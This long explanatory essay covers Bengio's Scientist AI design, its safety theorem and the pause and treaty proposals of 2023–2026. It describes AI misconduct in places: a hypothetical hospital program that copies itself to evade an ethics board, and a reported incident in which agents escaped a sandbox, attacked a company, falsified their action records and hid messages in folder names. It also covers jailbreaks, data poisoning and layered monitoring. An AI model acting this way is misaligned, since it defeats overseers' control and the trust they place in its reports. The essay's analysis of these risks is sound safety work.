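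As an example with invented numbers, suppose the data contain a thousand texts asserting that the Earth is flat. If the Earth were flat, such texts would be certain to exist. If it is round, they would exist only if some group had adopted a false belief and was repeating it, which has a probability of 1 in 100. The thousand texts therefore favor a flat Earth by 100 to 1. Another million texts from the same group would not change this ratio, because one group explains them all.

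If we now add five independent measurements, for instance of satellite orbits, that are each 100 times as likely on a round Earth, together they favor a round Earth by 100⁵, or 10 billion, to 1. If both shapes started out equally likely, the final odds are 100 million to 1 that the Earth is round. The Predictor should output about 0.00000001 when asked whether the Earth is flat, and nearly 1 when asked whether members of the group have said that it is flat.

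The result in this example depends mostly on the measurements. If the thousand texts instead made a false claim about a dead politician's private intentions, and the data contained nothing else on the subject, the same calculation would leave odds of 100 to 1 in favor of the claim, and the Predictor would report it as 99 percent probable. That answer would be honest in the team's sense, because it would match what the Predictor's prior and data support, but it would still be wrong. To do better, the Predictor would have to learn from other cases how often groups spread false stories about politicians.

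### Training without regard to consequences

LawZero's other main requirement, consequence invariance, is meant to keep the Predictor from learning to make its own forecasts come true. Training must never reward, penalize or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause in the world. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of records that its answers can't change. It still learns to forecast the consequences of actions, including the release of its own answers.

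The requirement also applies when developers choose between versions of the Predictor. They may compare the versions on the fixed data, but they may not keep the one whose answers led to better results after release. This would prevent the kind of selection in Harris's model, where people give more computing power to the AIs that impress them. It also forbids companies' routine practice of keeping whichever version their customers prefer.

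The team defines the property mathematically in terms of symmetry. In one of its examples, a marker moves one step left or right along a number line at each turn, and the published forecast influences the direction so that any forecast between 25 and 75 percent comes true. A forecaster could steer the marker to +5 by forecasting a likely step to the right whenever the marker was below +5 and to the left whenever it was above, and every forecast would be accurate. But left and right are equivalent in this world, so a forecaster with no preferences has to treat them as mirror images, which one that steers toward +5 doesn't do. The team points out that the symmetry doesn't rule out a forecaster that steers toward 0, because that forecaster is its own mirror image.

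The 2025 design handled self-fulfilling forecasts by having the AI answer as if it did not exist. The 2026 design instead uses a program around the Predictor, called the Scaffold, which evaluates what would happen if it released each possible forecast and looks for one that would come true. In the earlier bank example, forecasts of 5 percent and 95 percent both qualify. The Scaffold then selects one using a rule that people have written and can inspect, such as preferring less harm, and releases the 5 percent forecast.

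Hudson's intensive care unit is a harder case because no forecast comes true there. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest releasing the forecast with the smallest error. For those patients this is again 70 percent, so they do not get the extra care. Designers could write a rule that puts the patients first, but the released number would no longer be the most accurate one. The team also says that getting an AI to answer such hypothetical questions accurately is still an open problem.

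*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raised a philosophical objection to the idea that an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. The new design settles that complaint because the 2026 Predictor can model itself, at least enough to forecast the effects of its own answers.

### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

Training begins with a random network, which is very unlikely to have a coherent goal. The target of training is the exact Bayesian posterior, which has no preferences about the effects of its answers. The danger is that training might produce a harmful network between these two points, and no real network reaches the exact posterior.

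The Scaffold has a guardrail against harmful answers. Before releasing an answer, it uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the probability of a harm the designers specified, compared with saying nothing. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55 percent, but it also estimates a 30 percent chance that revealing this would lead to harm, so the Scaffold returns "noprediction" instead. A Predictor with the goal of causing a disaster would have to get past this check by underestimating the harm, usually many times over.

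Suppose the Predictor is checking a mental-health chatbot's replies, and severely harming 100 healthy users would take 100 wrongly approved replies to each. That is 10,000 errors, all in the same direction. If 1 percent of networks made any particular error, and the errors were independent, the share of networks that made all of them would be 0.01 to the power 10,000, or 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The team presents this only as an illustration, because errors in a neural network aren't independent.

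An appendix makes a geometric argument that doesn't assume errors are independent. A network's errors on a million questions, for example, can be represented as an arrow in a space with a million dimensions. If 10,000 of those questions matter for some harmful plan and the arrow points in a random direction, then on average 1 percent of its squared length lies along those 10,000 dimensions. By the team's formula, the chance that at least half of it does is less than 1 in 10³⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. Networks that make many errors on exactly the questions a plan depends on are therefore extremely rare among networks with the same total error.

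The main theorem combines this rarity with the effect of training:

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

Random untrained networks are sorted into bands by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, and R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. But if C is a billion, the bound is 1, which is uninformative. The proof is a few lines long, and the team says it is simple algebra once the reader accepts that C is limited.

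The argument depends on whether real errors resemble an arrow pointing in a random direction. They may not, because a single misunderstanding can skew thousands of answers at once. Suppose one network in a thousand comes to treat grateful users as healthy ones. It might then approve all 10,000 of the chatbot's harmful replies for the same reason, and R would be one in a thousand instead of a number with 20,000 zeros. The team acknowledges that the argument can fail if the errors a harmful plan needs lie in directions where networks commonly err.

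C might also be large. Forum writers have long argued that the best predictors may turn out to be planners, because planning helps with almost any problem. If so, training for accuracy could favor networks that plan, and some of those might have plans of their own. The team replies that the training signal does not specifically favor dangerous networks, so their share could increase only if danger happened to be linked to accuracy. The planning argument suggests one way that could happen.

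### What the team proves and what it assumes

LawZero says in its announcement that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The paper is more careful and separates the statements it proves from those it supports with informal arguments. The table lists the main statements and what could make each fail.

| Statement | Standing | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The exact posterior doesn't favor one future over an equivalent one | Proved from the definitions | The prior could itself be biased |
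| A dangerous Predictor is unlikely if C × R is small | Proved | Nobody can compute C or R in practice |
| With enough training, confident mistakes become rare | Proved, if the network converges on the posterior | It may not converge, and rare questions can still go wrong |
| A correct causal model is among those the system considers | Assumed | The true explanation may be missing |
| The data are informative, and nobody selected them to cause harm | Assumed | Somebody could poison the data or the sorting software |
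| The same causes operate in the future as in the past | Assumed | Something new could happen |
| Facts explain human texts better than a catalog of sayings does | Argued | The network may find another way to fit the texts |
| The network understands questions as people intend them | Argued | A word could acquire a hidden meaning |
| Dangerous networks are rare at every level of accuracy | Argued, with the geometric calculation | Harmful errors may share a cause |
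| Training doesn't concentrate on dangerous networks | Argued | Danger may go together with accuracy |
| A guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe enough over a whole period of use | Assumed | Many small permitted risks could add up |

Bengio's 2024 bounds also depended on the assumption of a correct causal model, and Carey's objection to assistance games still applies to it. The last row is the problem from the slot machine experiment, where small permitted risks added up, so developers would have to set a limit on the total risk. The guardrail also depends on the assumption that saying nothing is safe, which is reasonable when someone asks about toxins but not when a system is controlling a car.

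The team also has a simpler result for anyone who rejects the argument about C. In the limit of unlimited training, the Predictor matches the posterior and is as safe as the posterior's guardrail. But a developer can't use this result to determine whether a particular network is close enough to that limit.

### From predictor to agent

In 2023, readers of Bengio's first essay objected that a short program could turn his AI scientist into an agent. Bengio now wants to build an agent in much the same way. He told Wiblin that once you have an honest predictor, you can use it to estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and then choose actions based on those estimates.

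The safety goal distinguishes this from the hospital program described earlier, which evaded the ethics board because copying itself raised the chance of a cure from 60 to 70 percent. Suppose the program instead chooses the action most likely to result in both a cure and the board keeping its power to stop the trial. Waiting has about a 59 percent chance of achieving both, because the board almost certainly keeps that power. Copying itself has about a 0.7 percent chance, because the board then keeps that power only one time in a hundred, so the program waits.

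In the July paper, Bengio's team says that defining harm well enough to withstand optimization "would, on its own, arguably already solve the alignment problem." A rougher definition is enough for the Predictor because it doesn't optimize anything, and the definition only determines which answers the guardrail withholds. An agent that searches for the highest-scoring action does optimize against the definition, so the difficulty the team concedes is a much bigger problem for the agent than for the Predictor.

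An agent that searches through many actions is also more likely to find one the Predictor wrongly approves. If the Predictor approves one harmful action in a thousand, an agent that considers a thousand harmful actions has about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that gets approved. Bengio compared this to a jailbreak, in which a user finds words that get a model to ignore its rules. He proposed that the system estimate how far it can trust each answer and reject questions it can't answer reliably. He also wants the same model to serve as both agent and guardrail, so that, in Wiblin's summary, neither is trying to outwit the other. This should help, but a single model that picks the highest-scoring action will still tend to pick actions it has overrated.

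Bengio said in April that the same kind of mathematics would provide guarantees for the agent. The paper released in July leaves the safety of agents built around the Predictor to future work, so the theorem so far covers only the Predictor, which doesn't act. The paper also says that training the Predictor through interaction and feedback from results would bring back the pressure the design is meant to remove.

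### How the earlier objections fare

Greenblatt's objection about hidden knowledge was that nobody knows how to get a model to report what it knows instead of what a person would conclude. The two forms of record improve on this problem. In the vault example, "the diamond is in the vault" and "the guard said that the diamond is in the vault" are now separate statements, and the network learns to treat them differently from the start, so it should be less likely to answer the first by imitating the guard. The Explainer must also state its reasons in words, and training penalizes reasons whose probabilities are inconsistent with each other.

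But if the tampering fools every camera and every person, no record shows that the diamond is gone. The network has to apply the word "diamond" correctly in a case where the data can't confirm the answer. The team expects this to work because one meaning has to fit a huge number of different texts. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio says that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. He and his team accept that the network could hold beliefs it can't put into words, and that they haven't fully solved the problem. They have narrowed it to those beliefs and the assumption about meaning.

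The paper also narrows the objection that a predictor might secretly be an agent. Under the theorem, the answer depends on two quantities, C and R. Researchers could show that R is large by finding many dangerous networks at one level of accuracy. Showing that R is small would be much harder, because simple random sampling would hardly ever produce an accurate network to examine. The team suggests borrowing methods from statistical physics. It also says that the theorem covers only a single Predictor, so Raymond D's worry about collusion between AIs still stands.

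Competitiveness is a bigger problem for the plan. The team argues that its training method could in principle retain everything an ordinary language model learns. Bengio told Wiblin that Scientist AI might be more capable, since a model that learns causes should cope better with new situations. Wiblin doubted this because he would expect the companies to be investing more in the idea if it were true. Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that the companies were so focused on short-term survival that they concentrated on small changes to their current methods.

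Linch, a regular writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought Bengio was addressing the wrong disadvantage. In Linch's view, an AI that only gives advice will achieve less than one that acts, even if it knows just as much. Linch imagined two armies with superintelligent AI, one whose system answers questions about where to aim and another whose system has a gun and starts shooting. A business that asks for superhuman advice would be at the same disadvantage against one staffed entirely by superintelligent AIs. Linch was confused about how Bengio's proposed agent could perform as well without learning directly from the results of its actions.

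This is a sharper version of Gwern's old argument, and the 2026 paper doesn't answer it. The paper allows the Scaffold to use tools and run searches, which would save time, but a Scaffold that fired the gun would be one of the agents the theorem doesn't cover.

MichaelDickens, another writer on that forum, thought Scientist AI would be more promising if the world first banned superintelligence and developers then built the safer design carefully. He still expected this plan to end in everyone's death, but called it a better starting point. He had also described how reckless developers might use a truthful AI's advice, and he thought most of the safety would have to come from restraining them. Linch basically agreed about the need for restraint but was much more hopeful about the result. Linch would put the risk of disaster from misalignment below 1.5 percent if people had a truthful AI somewhat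 better than humans, used it, and held back the more dangerous approaches. But by default, Linch expected Scientist AI to be uncompetitive and to exist alongside more dangerous AI.

Misuse remains almost entirely unsolved. The design may resist some tricks, because the system treats a message telling it to ignore its instructions as a record that somebody wrote those words. Fornasiere and colleagues would also restrict access and stop public users from asking what an expert chemist would do in their position. None of this restrains the system's owner, who can remove the guardrail. LawZero says its argument doesn't by itself cover deliberate misuse.

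Bengio's worries have moved in this direction. He told Wiblin that a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship was "probably even more likely" than a loss of control, because he now sees a way to prevent loss of control. Somebody who wanted AIs to replace humanity could also tell one to "fend for yourself". He therefore wants international agreements as well as safer designs. His ranking depends on the technical approach working and on people adopting it. Someone who accepts Linch's argument would expect many developers not to adopt it, and would have less reason to think loss of control has become less likely.

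### One layer among several

Events in the summer of 2026 gave Bengio a reason to present the design more modestly. In July, OpenAI reported that AI agents in a cybersecurity test had broken out of their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Lu and Bengio's September article describes what later investigations found. The agents were supposed to work independently, but they discovered that they could leave notes for one another in the service that installed software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some developed ways to falsify the record of their actions. When OpenAI rebuilt the service and erased the notes, the agents began writing messages in folder names.

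Developers had trained these agents to achieve results, so the case isn't a counterexample to the theorem. It supports Bengio's fear of training by reward, but it also weakens one of his backup measures, which is to give the Predictor no memory between questions. The agents used a shared service as their memory, and a Predictor inside a larger system might have access to something similar.

Lu, of the Australian science agency CSIRO, and Bengio recommend several layers of protection. Scientist AI would estimate the consequences of an agent's proposed action, such as whether a software patch would fix a flaw or interrupt an essential service. Other software would limit the agent's permissions, independent checks would confirm what it was doing, and a separate monitor would watch it through a channel it couldn't influence. If the Predictor made a mistake, one of the other layers might catch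 it. This is close to the Swiss cheese approach that Hendrycks recommended in 2023, and it depends less on the theorem than relying on the Predictor alone would.

As of early December 2026, LawZero doesn't seem to have published any experimental results for Scientist AI, and no longtime researcher seems to have replied to the July paper in detail. According to Wiblin, LawZero plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also plans to fine-tune existing open models to behave more like Scientist AI, which loses the mathematical guarantees but could quickly show whether models can become more honest without becoming much less capable. LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors, while a frontier model would cost billions. In late July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA was donating computing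 resources to train and evaluate the main components at scale.

Researchers could test several of the assumptions on small models. They could repeat a false claim a thousand times in the data, then see whether the model still gives it a low probability of being true while correctly reporting who made it. They could also look for mistakes that thousands of answers share. If such mistakes are common even in small networks, that will undermine the argument that dangerous networks are rare. If they are uncommon, Bengio will have his first experimental evidence for the argument, though from networks far less capable than the ones that worry him.

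## Are regulation, pauses and treaties enough?

Bengio's design protects people only if developers use it, and many of them may prefer something faster. He and the other scientists have therefore asked governments to restrain developers, and their requests have become much more demanding since 2023. MIRI thought the early requests were far too weak. By 2026 the longtime researchers were also arguing among themselves about whether to stop AI development or only slow it down.

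### The letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories, who included Bengio and Russell, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose the pause if the laboratories refused. During the pause, laboratories would agree on safety rules that outside experts could audit, while governments would set up regulators, track large computing facilities and make developers liable for harm. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), an essay for the Journal of Democracy, Bengio explained that the aim was to gain time to examine the risks and put regulation in place.

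A week after the letter came out, Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that a six-month pause would be better than nothing. He had not signed, because he thought the letter understated the danger and was "asking for too little to solve it". He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the big computing clusters, track all AI chips sold, and be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike.

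Hinton did not sign either, because he was still at Google and did not want to criticize it or other companies until he had left. In May he told Reuters that a pause was "utterly unrealistic", although he wanted people to work very hard on the problem. He was right about the companies, since none of the leading laboratories paused. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company that July.

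Bengio wanted a pause to allow time for drafting audit rules, and six months might be long enough for that. Yudkowsky wanted time to solve alignment, which nobody at MIRI thought could be done in six months.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks runs, published a one-sentence statement. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement committed nobody to any policy, so people with very different plans could sign it, and a chief executive could sign it and keep building the technology. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Yudkowsky and Soares signed too, but in their 2025 book they called it a "severe understatement".

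### Licenses, audits and particular bills

The scientists set out their policies most fully in the 2024 *Science* paper, where they also asked for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. They wanted government institutions to have enough money and technical staff to keep up with the companies. The American AI Safety Institute then had an annual budget of $10 million, while the Food and Drug Administration had $6.7 billion.

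Under their proposals, developers would register key information about their most advanced systems, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Outside auditors would get deep access to a model from the start of its development, including permission to train it further. Developers would be liable for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. For exceptionally capable future models, governments should be ready to license development and to halt it if a model showed worrying abilities. Strict requirements would take effect automatically when AI reached certain milestones and relax if progress slowed. Developers would also have to show that their systems were safe, instead of regulators having to show that they were dangerous.

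The bills the scientists supported required much less. In 2024 Hinton, Bengio and Russell backed California's SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. The three scientists and the law professor Lawrence Lessig called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because he thought a law based on size and cost could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. Hinton and Bengio later supported New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in a weakened form in December 2025.

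### From regulation to prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, and this time Hinton signed along with Bengio and Russell. The signatories called for a prohibition on superintelligence, to be lifted only when most scientists agreed that developers could build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supported building it. Russell said the statement was only a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense.

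It was still a considerable change for Hinton, who had dismissed a six-month pause two and a half years earlier. But the new statement was easier for companies to accept than the old letter. The letter would have stopped work on their next models immediately, while the statement covered a kind of system that nobody had built. The statement also didn't specify how to tell where to stop, so a company could keep training more capable models and deny that any of them was superintelligent.

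In his April 2026 interview with Wiblin, Bengio also proposed that a coalition of countries, starting with democracies, develop advanced AI safely together. Members would promise never to use it to dominate other countries economically, politically or militarily, and would share the benefits widely. He didn't trust any single company or government with that much power, and thought a varied coalition would be more robust if one member turned bad. He thought middle powers such as Canada, Britain and Australia might overtake the leading laboratories by specializing in safety. He also wanted more research on how to verify agreements between countries that distrust each other, such as the United States and China.

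He also had a more immediate request, that companies stop letting AIs they can't trust design the next ones. He called that practice the "most crazy, dangerous bet" they were on track to make.

### MIRI's agreement

MIRI's technical governance team had been working on how governments could carry out a prohibition. Its research agenda from earlier in 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favored building an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI internationally. Countries would build it first and use it later to halt development. In November 2025 the team published a draft international agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues present it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* as one way to put October's call for a prohibition into practice.

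The United States and China would lead a coalition and run its executive council. The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could train another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models. The limit is a hundredth of the level at which SB 1047 would have required a safety plan.

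To enforce the limit, the coalition would find the world's AI chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections, whistleblowers and spying. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. An H100 can do roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about two years to do 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster isn't much of a threat at first.

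A small number of chips can do more as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a job that takes 16 chips two years would take them about three days after five years of progress. A single invention can also cause a large drop, as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, did when it cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. If algorithms kept improving, the coalition would eventually have to monitor home computers. The draft agreement therefore bans research that advances AI toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Perhaps a few thousand to tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, and governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Self-driving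 cars and other specialized AI would remain legal.

Countries that refused to join would face export controls, and a country that tried to build superintelligence would face diplomacy, then sanctions, then any other means members chose to disrupt its work. The draft leaves room for the airstrikes Yudkowsky proposed in 2023, though it doesn't mention them. The halt could last decades. Possible conditions for ending it include an alignment field with a record of solving its problems over several years, expert agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under worldwide monitoring.

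Scher and colleagues argue for the halt without relying on MIRI's estimate that extinction is over 90 percent likely. They point out that many experts put the chance at around 10 percent, and call even that unacceptable. Bengio put it at 20 percent in 2023, so by this argument he should already want something as strong as the halt. He could answer that the case for a halt also depends on whether it would work better than the alternatives.

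### Plan A

Some longtime researchers think regulation, pauses and treaties wouldn't be enough. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote about AI risk on LessWrong for years, worked at OpenAI until 2024, and now runs the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. In the group's *AI 2040*, a long scenario about how this might happen, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the delay. The group calls its recommended course Plan A. Plan S is a full shutdown of the kind MIRI advocates.

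Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, explains it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips and track down existing ones. The group thinks the two countries could find 98.5 percent of these. The chips go to data centers that both countries can audit. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a shared capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s, they stop at AIs about as capable as the greatest human geniuses and set billions of them to work on alignment and most other problems.

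The AIs might not be trustworthy, so the plan relies on controlling them. Network connections out of the data centers would be so slow that copying a model over them would take decades. AIs from rival companies would watch one another and report anything suspicious to people. If the research succeeded, aligned AIs would take the final say over things like nuclear weapons around 2040, while people kept making ordinary policy.

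Alexander gives several reasons for not waiting longer. Arms agreements tend to collapse, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. China might use its hidden 1.5 percent of chips to build a dangerous AI, though the group expects that to take more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms will eventually let almost anyone build one. Waiting also leaves the world exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that aligned AI might prevent.

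The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | What it bans | Who verifies | What ends the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Not settled | Six months or more, with safety rules in place |
| *Science* paper, 2024 | Nothing outright, but governments could halt a dangerous model | Governments and outside auditors | The developer shows that the system is safe |
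| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Superintelligence | Not settled | Scientific consensus on safety and public support |
| Bengio's coalition, 2026 | Using AI to dominate other countries | Not settled; needs research | Nothing; the promise is permanent |
| MIRI's agreement | Training above 10²⁴ operations and research toward superintelligence | Mainly the United States and China, by inspection and intelligence | A proven alignment field and controls on misuse |
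| Plan A | AI above a shared ceiling | The United States and China, auditing each other | The ceiling rises as safety research succeeds, with superintelligence around 2040 |

### If nobody can measure the danger

The scientists' 2024 rules depend on tests, because a regulator can refuse a dangerous model a license only after an auditor notices the danger. If auditors catch nine out of ten dangerous models, the chance that at least one of the first seven submitted will pass is about 52 percent. A 90 percent success rate offers little reassurance if the model that passes could kill everyone. Scher and colleagues make a similar argument against delaying a pause until models become dangerous. Nobody can reliably predict when that will happen, and a halt has to come before anyone trains such a model, because afterwards governments would also have to control its use.

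The scientists partly avoid this problem by requiring developers to prove that their models are safe. If a regulator applied that rule strictly and nobody could supply the proof, it would never license a powerful model. The rule would then amount to MIRI's halt, enforced case by case. The difference between the two proposals therefore depends mostly on what regulators would accept as proof. A company with billions of dollars at stake will argue that its tests are good enough, and a government that wants to stay ahead of China may agree.

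The AI Futures Project shares this doubt about relying on such judgments. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the project, supports giving governments the power to block dangerous models but thinks the present state of risk assessment makes contested decisions unavoidable. He and his colleagues prefer to limit how much computing power companies use for AI research, which an inspector can measure. Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, has helped develop such a proposal, which begins with verified disclosures of how companies use their computing power.

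The amount of computing used in training isn't a perfect measure of danger either, because a run of 10²⁴ operations will produce a more capable model in five years than it does today, unless the ban on research works. But an error in counting chips is easier to find than an error in judging an AI's motives.

### Would a halt work?

MIRI's team admits that neither the American nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign the agreement it proposes. It expects this to change if leaders come to understand the danger, and proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. It estimates that the United States would gain only about six months by pausing alone before a Chinese company caught up, and perhaps a couple of years from an agreement with China that was not enforced in other countries.

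Critics also fear what governments might do with lists of researchers, control of chips and inspectors in every data center. Scher and colleagues concede the risk but think the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. Bengio also fears such concentrated power and would prefer to spread control among countries, while MIRI would give two of the strongest governments the main say over the halt. If those two governments worked together to repress people, a broader coalition would be better able to resist.

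The objection about stability is harder to settle. If an agreement had a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 60 percent chance of lasting 10 years and a 21 percent chance of lasting 30. Plan A therefore calls for doing as much safety research as possible in the early years, with the help of capable AIs. MIRI thinks those AIs are the weak point, because early ones may not be able to solve alignment and ones that are able may be too dangerous to use.

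Will MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism movement, had a broader objection to MIRI's approach. In a discussion quoted in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he said it was closer to putting all the eggs in one basket and that he would rather try many things at once. This criticism is strongest if the other measures have a good chance of working, but MIRI doubts that they do and fears they will be used to justify continuing the race.

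But modest measures can also prepare for a halt. An agency that registers models and tracks chips for ordinary regulation will know where the chips are if its government later decides to stop. MIRI's staged plan relies on this. Waiting makes a limit harder to enforce, though. If two years pass before anyone sets one, algorithms may need only a ninth of the computing they need now, and there will be many more chips to find.

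### The objections to Plan A

Plan A drew criticism from both directions. Many readers didn't believe that superintelligence was coming soon, so they saw no reason to slow down. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, includes a wide range of responses from those who did. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had criticized Bengio's guardrail, called it the best plan anyone had written up, though he didn't think it was likely to happen. He liked that governments could carry out part of it, or do it badly, and still gain something.

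Soares called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, "bar none", but doubted that it would work. He expected people and AIs working on alignment together to convince themselves of wrong answers. He thought the honest answer would probably be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people would be unlikely to listen. He hoped Plan A might produce enough evidence for that answer to persuade world leaders to switch to Plan S.

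Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* shows how the pause itself could become dangerous. During the 2030s, more and more companies and countries would have large numbers of chips and know of powerful techniques that the deal forbade them to use. A single project that secretly used these techniques might have superintelligence within a week. Every country would know this, so each would be tempted to cheat before somebody else did. Plan A would deter cheating partly by making each side able to destroy the other's computing facilities, though a side that did so would lose its own.

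Another critical post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that the scenario describes in detail how both governments would watch the chips and threaten each other, but has almost nothing on the procedures for deciding what to allow. Those procedures matter because the shared ceiling will have to be adjusted. One LessWrong commenter imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a method that made its AI subtly smarter. In the commenter's example, the American regulator has 200 employees, a quarter of whom joined out of concern about an ocean data center harming fish. By the time the regulator has spoken to its Indian counterpart, other companies have copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over it.

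The commenter proposed dismantling the factories that make advanced chips and the machines inside them, arguing that governments are better at controlling physical objects than ideas, and that if the deal collapsed, rebuilding the industry and catching up might take 10 to 20 years. One of Plan A's authors thought this "plausibly as good or better", but worried that anyone who hid a stock of chips would have a much bigger advantage once everyone else had given theirs up. MIRI had considered the same idea but left the chips in place to preserve the safe uses of existing AI.

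People also disagreed about secrecy. Plan A requires companies to publish their research ideas, so that outsiders can judge the risks and no company gains from a secret discovery. Another commenter wanted laws against spreading new AI discoveries, like those on military radar and nuclear weapons, because much of AI's progress came from researchers giving away discoveries such as the transformer. The author replied that such laws might help in some ways but would damage public debate about whether an AI was safe.

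### Closer positions in 2026

By the end of 2026, the people behind Plan A had moved toward MIRI's position. One of them had written in July that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". In December, Lifland wrote that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate either Plan A or MIRI's agreement. If China insisted on racing, Lifland thought the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing. Kokotajlo said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

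The AI companies' positions shifted too, though much less. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of the leading companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. This is close to the first half of MIRI's "Off Switch" agenda, but without a commitment to use the switch. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly.

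Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who published a book on such dangers in 2016, compared this to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50. "You need to stop the car!" he wrote. Amodei later announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its successors. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wrote that 85 kilometers an hour would have been a fairer figure than 50. Lifland was less critical of the idea. He and his colleagues estimated that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the 60 to 90 days Amodei wanted in law would delay it by about two months. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and Lifland thinks making the risk very small would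 take many years.

Longtime researchers spent part of the autumn arguing about whether one company should stop by itself. Scott Alexander criticized campaigners who mainly demanded this, but Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledged in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supported a global pause. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a better version, in which the company moves its staff to alignment and products, and starts training again if its rivals don't follow. This answers the complaint that a careful company would simply give up its lead, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone would follow.

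In 2023 Bengio asked AI companies for a six-month pause, but his language has moved closer to MIRI's. On 23 September he told the UN Security Council that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He has since written an open letter asking people who work at those companies to consider leaving, according to *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026).

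Bengio and MIRI still disagree about what should happen after the race stops. Bengio wants a coalition to build advanced AI by a safer method, and his Scientist AI would eventually need a training run far above MIRI's limit. Even a medium-sized version would need special permission under the agreement, because inspectors would allow only approved training methods. MIRI would accept a cautious international project only after alignment researchers had proved themselves over several years. Bengio thinks he may already have the method such a project needs, and the halt would make it harder for him to test it.
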